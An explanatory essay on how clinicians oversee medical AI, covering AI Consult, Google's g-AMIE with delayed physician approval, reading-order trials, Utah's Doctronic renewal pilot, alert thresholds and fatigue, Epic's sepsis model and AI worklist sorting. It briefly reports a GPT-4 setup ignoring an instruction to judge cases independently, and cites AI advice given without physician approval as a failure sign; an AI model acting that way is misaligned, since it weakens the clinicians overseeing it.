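Penda Health runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. The first version of its AI system, AI Consult, commented on a visit only when the clinician asked, so it could miss mistakes by clinicians who were confidently wrong and saw no reason to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda rebuilt the system to run in the background and check the record at set points, for example when the clinician enters vital signs and the main complaint, and again after the history and examination.

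AI Consult grades its comments by colour so that it does not interrupt every visit. Green means it found no concern. Yellow marks a moderate concern, and the clinician can open the comment or ignore it. Red marks a possible safety problem, and the clinician has to read the comment before continuing. The clinician makes the decision in every case.

The study compared clinicians with and without access to AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access. These are relative reductions, so the great majority of errors remained. The benefit also depended on Penda encouraging clinicians to use the system, so a clinic that switches on similar software without that encouragement should expect a smaller benefit.

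OpenAI, whose model AI Consult used, carried out the study with Penda, which is one reason for caution. Another is that the raters worked from the visit records. A clinician who writes fuller notes after a prompt may appear to make fewer errors without treating patients any better, so counting errors in the notes cannot replace a trial that tracks patient outcomes.

Advice during care is easier to act on than a check at the end of the day. If the software flags that nobody has asked a feverish child's mother about a stiff neck, the clinician can ask her immediately, whereas an hour later somebody would have to phone her. Automation bias is also likely to be weaker, because the clinician has already examined the patient and started to form an opinion before the advice appears.

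The arrangement fails if clinicians click past the warnings or receive them too late. A clinic can count the visits that end with a red warning unresolved and review a sample to see whether the clinician had a good reason. It should also check whether each warning arrived before the clinician prescribed and before the patient left. If comments regularly arrive after the patient has left, clinicians are no longer getting advice during care, even if they agree with every comment.

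### Delayed approval in Google's g-AMIE

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google research system in which the patient talks to the AI first and a physician makes the decisions later. *AMIE* stands for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, a conversational system for diagnosis, and the *g* stands for "guardrailed". The system asks about the patient's symptoms and history in a text chat but withholds any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. It then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews and edits the note and message in an interface called the clinician cockpit, and the patient receives advice only if the physician authorises it.

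Separating the conversation from the decision lets the physician and patient be available at different times. One physician can work through finished cases in a single session, including those from patients who wrote at midnight. The patient has also answered follow-up questions before the physician sees the case, whereas in approval before sending, a doctor may have to reply to a message without anyone having asked those questions.

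Google tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients. It compared the system with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and with primary care physicians, all of whom also had to take a history without giving advice. Evaluators rated g-AMIE higher than both groups for its history-taking, case summaries and proposed plans, and the final decisions after physician review were also better. Physicians spent less time supervising g-AMIE than physicians in earlier work had spent on whole consultations.

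The comparison probably favors the AI. Clinicians rarely have to question a patient while withholding their opinion, so the human groups were working in an unfamiliar way. The patients were also actors with scripted illnesses, so they didn't get worse while waiting for a reply. In a real clinic, approval has to come soon enough for the sickest patient in the queue. A patient who reports crushing chest pain needs to be told immediately to call an ambulance, so the service has to allow that instruction without waiting for approval.

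Delayed approval also has a less visible weakness. The physician reads a history that the AI took and summarised, and the note does not show which questions the AI left out. The physician therefore needs an easy way to send the patient another question, and enough time to wait for the answer.

One sign of failure is the age of the oldest unapproved case, which shows a growing delay that can be missed in the average wait. Another is patients going to an emergency department before anybody has authorised their plan. Staff should also read some of the transcripts for advice the AI gave without approval. If the AI tells a patient that a lump "sounds harmless", the patient may stop waiting for the physician's answer.

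### Whether the AI or the clinician gives the first opinion

When both the AI and a clinician assess a case, a clinician who sees the AI's answer first may *anchor* on it, meaning they stay too close to that answer. Asking the clinician to go first should prevent this, but it takes extra work, and a busy clinician may give a token answer.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. The physicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. In the AI-first group, physicians could use the AI from the start. In the clinician-first group, they answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answers. Graders who did not know which group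 an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of clinician-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. The AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's treatment, but this was a secondary result and so is weaker evidence. The AI-first group also averaged 631 seconds per case against 688, though that difference could be due to chance as well.

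These results do not settle which order is safer. The AI was better than the unaided physicians on these cases, so anchoring on its answer usually helped. A hospital also needs to know what happens when the AI is wrong, which the trial was not designed to test. There is a hint in the results from the clinician-first group, where physicians' scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's assessment. The researchers could count both changes because these physicians had recorded their own answers first.

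The physicians' answers also anchored the AI. In the clinician-first group, physicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently failed to do so. In a sample of 29 cases from this group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% for matched cases in which the AI had not seen the physicians' answers.

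A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore send the case to the AI without the clinician's answer and hide the AI's output until the clinician has committed to an answer. Telling the model to ignore the clinician's answer is not enough. The models have changed since this trial, so a hospital should repeat the comparison with its own system. If the AI agrees with clinicians much more often when it can see their answers, its agreement does not count as an independent opinion.

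### Utah's staged release of prescription renewals

Utah is testing an arrangement in which review first happens before the AI acts, then moves to after it acts as evidence builds up. The company Doctronic runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It verifies the patient's identity and checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

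The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) originally set out these phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The original threshold for leaving phase 1, 250 patients, was weak because Doctronic's list had about 190 drugs. That averages little more than one patient per drug, and a few common drugs could have made up most of the total. Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed terms did not require this. The state has since changed the terms so that each group of medications moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions within that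 group and with the office's approval.

The new threshold is much better, but 250 cases cannot rule out rare errors. If the AI made a serious error in 1.2% of renewals, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 250. Over 100,000 renewals, the same rate would mean 1,200 serious errors.

Physicians objected to the pilot itself. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that the pilot was still in phase 1, with a physician reviewing every renewal. This addressed the concern about current patients but not the one about later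 phases.

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

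For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals, and physicians questioned about 65 of them. In phase 3, most of those 65 would go to the pharmacy without anybody asking for the missing information. A second physician reviewed only the questioned cases and usually found the renewal appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians supported the renewal in 97% of cases, which leaves about 22 per 1,000 requests that neither supported. The 97% is generous because reviewing only the questioned cases could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

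The state of Utah responds to such doubts by noting that physicians also disagree with each other. In its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, it describes reviewers as agreeing with the AI as often as they agree among themselves. That is a reasonable standard for matters of judgement. But the reviewers judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered, so they and the AI may have been missing the same information, which would make their agreement less reassuring.

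The office examined this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has received, but it does not reliably show that the patient's kidneys are getting worse or that a specialist stopped the drug last month. As a result, the AI and the physician can agree on a wrong renewal. The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full record or have a free video or phone appointment, but let them decline both. The office argues that ordinary renewals often rest on equally limited information, since covering doctors approve long queues of requests and pharmacists in most states can supply emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. It concedes that the full record matters most for long-term conditions.

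The state has removed the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), although the company expected to move to full automation soon. The American College of Physicians has urged the medical board to oppose that move unless independently validated evidence supports it. Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and the office must decide on any extension.

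The later phases differ more than their descriptions suggest. In phase 2, a physician who reviews a renewal the same day may be able to stop it before the patient takes a tablet. The signed terms require a review of every renewal in this phase, although Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check of 10% of cases, which would remove most of that protection. In phase 3, most patients lack this protection because only a sample of renewals is reviewed. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes the same dangerous error in five of them. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 5% sample has a 23% chance. Even with 10% samples, the error would continue for more than two months on average before a sample included it, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

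Other warning signs therefore matter more once sampling begins, such as more queries from pharmacists, reports of side effects, and a sudden fall in the share of cases the AI passes to a physician. Such a fall could mean that the system has improved or that it has stopped recognising difficult cases. Doctronic has said that it can adjust its system to approve more renewals after results showed it was overcautious. A hospital or regulator overseeing such a system should treat it as new after each adjustment and return to full review for a while.

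Utah's newer agreements have stricter terms for AI that starts treatment, such as Nolla Health's system for mild acne. At first, two physicians independently review every prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stops. Doctronic's 91% would fall short, although its system renews prescriptions, which is a different task. After a severe adverse event, the newer systems return to full physician review, which works only if the company still has enough physicians.

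## Setting the number of alerts to match the staff

Even a well-placed review step fails if more cases arrive than staff have time to examine. Choosing an alert threshold therefore also means choosing the reviewers' workload.

### The workload condition

The number of cases that need review, multiplied by the minutes a proper review takes, must not exceed the minutes staff have available. Suppose a nurse works a twelve-hour shift, and medicines, personal care, notes, handovers and breaks take up ten and a half hours. That leaves 90 minutes for alerts. If a proper review takes ten minutes, including the walk to the bed and new measurements, the nurse can review at most nine alerts per shift.

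| Alerts per shift | Minutes needed | Minutes available per alert |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 15 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 |
| 18 | 180 | 5 |
| 36 | 360 | 2.5 |

If the hospital lowers the threshold and the alerts double from nine to 18, the nurse has five minutes for each. She can rush through all 18, review nine properly and ignore the rest, or take another 90 minutes from her other work.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for sound review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs to review, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewers' available time. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis, so it doesn't give an exact number of alerts at which reviews stop being sound. There is some evidence from patent offices that review quality falls when reviewers have less time. When promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted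 more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Naito's main concern is work that outsiders can send in without limit, such as patent applications. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up with it for only 2.6 years. This argument doesn't apply to diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls the caseload, or to alerts, because the hospital sets the threshold. Patient messages are more like patent applications, because a clinic can't control how many its patients write.

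A hospital that fails the condition can raise the threshold, stop repeat alerts, or switch the system off on wards where the problem is rare. It can shorten each review by showing the measurements behind the score. It can also add staff, as Kaiser Permanente did by having nurses screen alerts remotely. Whichever it chooses, it should measure the minutes per review by timing real reviews on a normal night, because a guess of four minutes makes almost any threshold look workable. Even if the hospital meets the condition over a whole shift, staff can still be overloaded in a busy hour, when the order in which they review alerts starts to matter.

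### How too many flags displace the patients who need care

The workload condition limits the number of alerts but doesn't determine the best number. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) work out the best number with a simple model in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. In their main example, 100 people have a need for care spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the software ranks them perfectly. A person without a flag has a 0.1 chance of coming forward for care, perhaps because a relative is worried or a nurse notices something. A flag raises that chance only to 0.6, because people ignore messages and staff miss alerts.

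The service has a fixed number of places. If more people come forward than it can see, chance decides who gets one, roughly as it does at a first-come, first-served clinic.

Suppose a hospital has 40 places for 100 people and flags the 40 with the greatest need. About 24 of them come forward, along with six of the other 60, so 30 places are filled and ten stay empty. If the hospital instead flags the 60 with the greatest need, 36 flagged and four unflagged people come forward, which fills all 40 places. Fewer flags would leave places empty, and more would let people with less need compete for them.

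The service fills its ten places even if the hospital flags nobody, but the ten people who come forward are then a random group, with an average need of 0.50. The table shows what happens as the hospital flags more people.

| Share flagged | People who come forward | Average need among the ten seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 25 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 30 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 40 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 60 | 0.50 |

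If the hospital flags 30% of people, 18 flagged people come forward with an average need of 0.85, and seven unflagged people with an average of 0.35. The average for all 25 is 0.71, which is also the expected average among those seen, because the ten places are assigned by chance. Flagging more people adds candidates with less need, who take some of the places from people with more need. Chan and colleagues call this cannibalisation. If the hospital flags everyone, the average falls to 0.50, the same as without the software.

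For a flagged share *f*, the average need is

(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5*f* × (1 − *f*/2)) / (0.1 + 0.5*f*).

The denominator is the share of people who come forward, which is a tenth of everyone plus an extra half of those flagged. The numerator weights each group by its average need, which is 0.5 for the whole population and 1 − *f*/2 for the flagged group. The maximum is at *f* = 29%, which Chan and colleagues round to 30%.

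The curve is very flat near its peak. Flagging 20% gives an average of 0.70, the same as flagging 40% and only 0.01 below the best possible result, so a hospital doesn't need to find the exact best percentage. It has good reason to prefer the lower end of the range, though, because 20 people come forward at 20% and 30 at 40%, and somebody has to deal with those who don't get a place. The model doesn't include a penalty for leaving people without a place.

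The general rule is to flag whichever is larger, the share that just fills the places or the share that gives the highest average need. With 40 places, these are 60% and about 30%, so the hospital flags 60%. With ten places, they are 0% and about 30%, so it flags about 30%. Below about 25 places, the larger share stays at about 30%, so on this model a hospital should keep flagging that share even if it loses half its remaining staff.

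That last result conflicts with the workload condition because it assumes that surplus alerts add no work for staff. This is reasonable for a screening programme that sends text messages and fills its appointments, but not for a ward where a nurse has to open each alert to find out whether it matters. On such a ward, the hospital should flag fewer people than the model's recommended number.

The result also depends on some people coming forward without a flag. If only flagged people came forward, still with a chance of 0.6, the hospital could fill its ten places by flagging the top 17%, and their average need would be about 0.92. If staff always saw the neediest people first, low-need cases could not displace anyone, and flagging everybody would do no harm in the model.

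### A simulation with data from eight hospitals

Chan and colleagues then applied the model to sepsis alerts, using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospital system was considering having a physician assistant check patients whom a risk score had put on a watch list. In each of 8,000 simulated rounds, the researchers drew 200 patients, applied a threshold, and counted how many patients with sepsis the physician assistant reached within an eight-hour shift. They varied the number of checks per shift from ten to 100.

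They compared the best threshold for each number of checks with two fixed thresholds, which flagged the top 20% and the top 40% of patients. Hospitals often choose fixed thresholds like these to reach a target sensitivity, regardless of staffing. At worst, the fixed thresholds lost 40% of the best threshold's benefit. Making up that loss would take about 67% more checks per shift. The loss disappeared where a fixed threshold happened to suit the staffing, and grew again when there were too few alerts to keep the staff busy.

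The simulation also compared two prediction models by their *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The current version of the sepsis model from Epic, a US medical records software company, had an AUC of 0.826, and a model the researchers trained themselves had 0.806. With 10 to 30 checks per shift and each model at its own best threshold, the researchers' model found 13.1% more sepsis cases on average, and up to 22.8% more, despite its lower AUC.

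This is possible because AUC gives equal weight to every threshold, including many that a hospital would never use. Someone who can check 20 of 200 patients uses only a small part of the range of thresholds, and the researchers' model happened to be better there. A hospital choosing between products should compare how many true cases each finds at the number of alerts its staff can answer.

These results come from a simulation, and nobody has shown that changing the threshold this way gets more patients treated in time. The 200 patients per shift and the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 are a clinician's estimates. Chan and colleagues assume that every patient the physician assistant checks gets timely treatment if they need it, and that patients are picked for checks at random. They also tried versions in which half or all of the checks went to the patients with the highest scores. The fixed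 thresholds still did badly, losing up to 50% when checks were scarce.

The most doubtful assumption is that staff respond to 60% of alerts however many they receive. Flagging the top 40% of patients instead of the top 20% doubled the number of flags but raised sensitivity only from 66% to 78%. If the extra alerts make staff at least 16% less likely to recognise a true case when they look at it, the hospital will find fewer cases than it did with half as many alerts.

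### Measuring alert fatigue

Staff respond less when they get more alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received between 2010 and 2013. The typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year, about things such as vaccines and cancer screening, and accepted 19% of them. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%.

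The researchers wanted to distinguish between two possible explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, where clinicians have too much information to sort at once. The other is habituation, where they get used to an alert and stop noticing it, even if they get few alerts. A hospital would address overload by sending fewer alerts, and habituation by changing how an old alert looks.

The data fit the overload explanation better. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was a further 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. However, Ancker and colleagues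 cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Because the acceptance rate drops 30% with each additional reminder, extra alerts can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Going from two reminders per visit to three increases the total accepted by about 5%. Going from three to four reduces it by about 7%, because the lower acceptance rate outweighs the extra reminder. The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2 reminders per visit.

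This calculation treats the association as cause and effect, which the study can't establish. Clinicians who get many reminders per visit also tend to have sicker patients. The researchers adjusted for that, but a visit with four problems still leaves less time for any reminder. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure. Doctors often have good reason to override a drug alert, so an acceptance rate below 1% may mean that nearly all the alerts were useless, not that the doctors were tired of them.

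Findings from hospital wards are similar but less exact. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* includes 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff turned alarms off because nurses had been unable to keep up with them in the past.

Asking staff whether they feel fatigued can mislead a hospital. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A better measure is how often staff act on alerts that turn out to be true, and whether they do so less often in weeks with more alerts.

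### What Epic's sepsis model demands of staff

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A 2021 external validation at the University of Michigan's hospitals found that it worked poorly, with an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. It flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one in eight of the 6,971 flagged patients had sepsis, and many of those were already getting antibiotics on time. The alert could have helped only the 183 who had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

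That result no longer applies to hospitals that have upgraded. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses a different method and lets each hospital adjust it to local data. Epic reported in August 2025 that organisations running 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one (cited in Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

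Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version performed better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
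| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A hospital can't copy another hospital's alert threshold. A threshold of 14 in Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

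The last two rows describe the same system and differ mainly in what they count. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts over a long stay. Between one in eight and one in four flagged patients had sepsis at some point. But if each alert is counted separately, and only sepsis within the next 12 hours counts as a case, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. At ten minutes per alert, that is between three and a half and nearly six hours of work. Repeat alerts should take less time, but a hospital that plans its staffing from the per-patient figure will have far too few people.

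Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even wider gap in a Boston-area hospital network. The model gave six false alerts for every true one when measured per hospitalisation but 24 when measured per prediction, and its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The network had not adjusted the model to its own patients, which may partly explain the poor result.

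A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by silencing the system for some hours after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend this. They calculated that an eight-hour silence would cut alerts substantially, although most of the remaining alerts would still be false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, however, the AUC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that patients who will develop sepsis often set off an early alert, and the silence then blocks the warnings closer to the event. The drop would probably be smaller with a locally adjusted model, but a hospital should still check which warnings it would lose before introducing a silence. It could start the silence only after somebody has examined the patient, and end it early if the score rises sharply, though neither team tested that.

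Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the new version without showing anyone the scores, which let it estimate the workload before any nurse received an alert. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals over five and a half months. At a threshold of 9, the locally trained model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find each case.

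By these figures, the model would have flagged about 42,000 encounters in 168 days, or 250 a day. If each took ten minutes to review, the nine hospitals would need about 42 hours of staff time a day to find 29 patients with sepsis, counting only one alert per patient. Whether an hour and a half per septic patient is justified depends on how many of them the staff would have recognised anyway. It also depends on how sepsis is defined, since the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three official definitions.

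A trial run like this can also show when alerts will come. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay were high enough for an alert, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Most of the work would therefore fall on the emergency department, and a threshold that suits a ward could produce more alerts there than staff could review.

These studies show that the model has improved a great deal since 2021, but most of its alerts are still false. None of them tested whether patients did better. A hospital considering the model should run it silently for a few months, count the alerts on each unit at several thresholds, and pick a threshold for each unit that produces no more alerts than its staff can answer.

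### Work that AI adds for nurses and work it saves

Alerts are only part of the checking that AI creates. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, describes a night shift at a US hospital. While a nurse is looking in on one patient, a remote "virtual nurse" alerts her to go to another who might fall. Later she checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections. Software meant to handle discharges can't understand an older man's accent, and he wants to talk to a person. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

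Susan, the nurse, is a fictional character whom Wells and Park based on the experiences of real nurses. They compiled their list of tools from focus groups, industry and news sources, and workshop feedback. This method is good for finding work that no computer log records, such as checking a summary for omissions, but it can't show how common these experiences are or how many minutes they take. Nurses with complaints may also have been more willing to take part.

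AI can also reduce the number of staff available to check alerts. Gelonghui (格隆汇, 2026), a Chinese financial news service that summarised the report, says nurses complained that Timpani, a scheduling tool, had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave, and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. An alert threshold chosen for a unit with five nurses is wrong on a night when only three are working.

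There is also hope that AI will free nurses from paperwork. McKinsey's *The pulse of nurses perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery* cites a 2023 estimate by McKinsey and the American Nurses Foundation that about 20% of a nurse's shift could be freed up. In a twelve-hour shift, that would be 144 minutes, enough for 14 more alerts at ten minutes each. But this is an estimate of what might be possible, and nobody measured it on a ward using AI.

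Twenter (2026), in *Nurses' daily AI use doubles*, reports that 32% of nurses now use AI every day, mainly for patient education, communication and administration. This suggests that they find some of the tools useful, although people also use tools because their employer requires it. The figure doesn't measure whether AI saves nurses time, and the primary care study of drafted replies found that they saved no time.

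The complaints and the estimate can both be right, because a tool can save time on one task and create work on another. A hospital can find out which effect is larger by timing work on the same ward before and after it introduces a tool, including the minutes nurses spend on corrections and new alerts. If each nurse saves 40 minutes on notes but spends 50 on corrections and alerts, the vendor can truthfully advertise a 40-minute saving even though each nurse has ten fewer minutes for patients. Even a net saving gives nurses more time for review only if managers leave that time free. If managers give each nurse another patient, nurses will have more alerts to answer without more time to answer them.

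## Ordering the queue and handling overload

When several cases wait for one reader, the reading order determines which patients get help within the time window. Many services take cases in order of arrival. AI can move suspicious cases to the front, which shortens the wait for those patients but lengthens it for others in the queue.

### First come, first served or flagged cases first

Suppose one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, eight an hour on average. Her reading times also vary at random around an average of six minutes, so she could read ten an hour and is busy 80% of the time. The average wait is still 24 minutes, because scans arrive in bunches and some take twenty minutes to read.

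If *ρ* is the share of time she is busy and *S* is the average reading time, the average wait is *ρS* / (1 − *ρ*), which here is 0.8 × 6 / 0.2. The denominator is the share of time she is free, and as it approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

Now suppose software flags 10% of the scans. The radiologist finishes the scan she is reading, then takes any flagged scan before the rest. A new flagged scan first waits for any reading in progress. She is busy 80% of the time and, with reading times this variable, a reading in progress has six minutes left on average, so this wait averages 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 minutes. Earlier flagged scans, which take up 8% of her time, raise the average wait to 4.8 / 0.92, or 5.2 minutes. An unflagged scan waits behind everything already there and any flagged scans that arrive while it waits, so its average wait is 5.2 / 0.2, or 26 minutes.

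The table repeats the calculation for a quieter and a busier service, with waits in minutes.

| Scans per hour | Time the reader is busy | Everyone, in order of arrival | Flagged scans, with priority | Unflagged scans, with priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 80% | 24 | 5 | 26 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 | 6 | 126 |

Giving flagged patients priority shortens their wait by three minutes in the quiet service and 108 minutes in the stretched one, so a hospital where scans rarely wait has little to gain from buying software to sort them. In every row, the average wait across all patients is the same with or without priority, because sorting the list doesn't make anyone read faster.

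The radiologist could also set aside the current scan whenever a flagged one arrives. At eight scans an hour, flagged scans would then wait about half a minute, and the others would be delayed by only another half minute on average. But the formula assumes interruptions do no harm, and a radiologist who returns to a half-read scan may have to start again or overlook something.

### What happens to an urgent case that the AI misses

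If the software misses a patient's bleed, that patient waits with the unflagged scans. In the busiest service above, this means someone who needs urgent help waits 126 minutes instead of 114. False alarms make the wait for unflagged patients even longer. If eight scans arrived an hour and the software flagged half of them, flagged patients would wait eight minutes and the rest 40, compared with 24 for everyone without the software.

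A shorter average wait can hide longer waits for some urgent patients. When eight scans arrive an hour and 10% are flagged, software that catches 80% of urgent cases cuts the average wait for urgent cases from 24 minutes to about nine. But the one urgent patient in five whose scan the software misses waits longer than before.

The effect appears clearly in Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. The team simulated about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a university hospital in Hamburg. The most urgent finding was pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. These are the times from X-ray to finished report for patients who had one:

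| Order of the list | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes |
| AI priority | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| AI priority with a limit on waiting | 39 minutes | 979 minutes |

The AI missed 18% of the pneumothoraces, and some of those X-rays went to the bottom of the list. A more sensitive setting missed only 5%, but it flagged far more X-rays without a pneumothorax, and the longest time rose to 1,293 minutes. With a perfect classifier, the longest time was 320 minutes, so most of the extreme delay came from the AI's errors.

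The limit in the last row moves any X-ray that has waited too long to the front, whatever priority the AI gave it. It removed most of the added delay and added three minutes to the average wait for pneumothorax patients. The longest time is a single worst case, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. A hospital that lets AI sort a list should set such a limit, well inside the time window of the most urgent condition it expects to find. If many cases reach the limit every day, the list is in effect back in order of arrival, and the hospital needs more readers.

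### Reordering head scans for brain haemorrhage

Bleeding inside the skull can kill within hours, and a plain CT scan of the head usually shows it. Between September 2017 and March 2019, Thomas O'Neill and colleagues introduced AI at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center to flag such bleeds. In the first phase, the AI showed a pop-up on a side monitor. In the second, it marked the scan in the radiologists' worklist, and in the third, the radiologists used the mark to reorder the list.

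Radiology Business' *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists' CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times* reports that reordering the list cut the average wait from about 15.75 minutes to 12.01. Neither the pop-up nor the mark alone changed the wait, according to the study's abstract, which accompanies the commentary *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*. A pop-up leaves the scan where it was in the list, so the radiologist has to notice the message, believe it and find the scan.

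Cody Savage and colleagues later compared 9,954 head scans from two periods in 2021, one in which radiologists worked without AI and one in which they used a product from the company Aidoc. Reports on scans that showed a bleed took 149.9 minutes with the AI and 147.1 without, a difference that could be chance, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*. Savage's team concluded that the tool improved neither accuracy nor report times, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. The product notified radiologists through a pop-up, which had no effect in Texas either. Despite the apparent conflict with O'Neill's results, both studies therefore indicate that a notice alone isn't enough, and Savage's provides little evidence about reordering.

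Both studies describe software and working habits from between 2017 and 2021, and both compared one period with another, so other changes in the department could have affected the results. The Texas study also covered only plain head CT. Two radiology experts in Wisconsin objected, according to Health Imaging, that many reading lists mix different types of examination. Moving a head scan up a mixed list can delay a chest scan that shows a blood clot in the lung.

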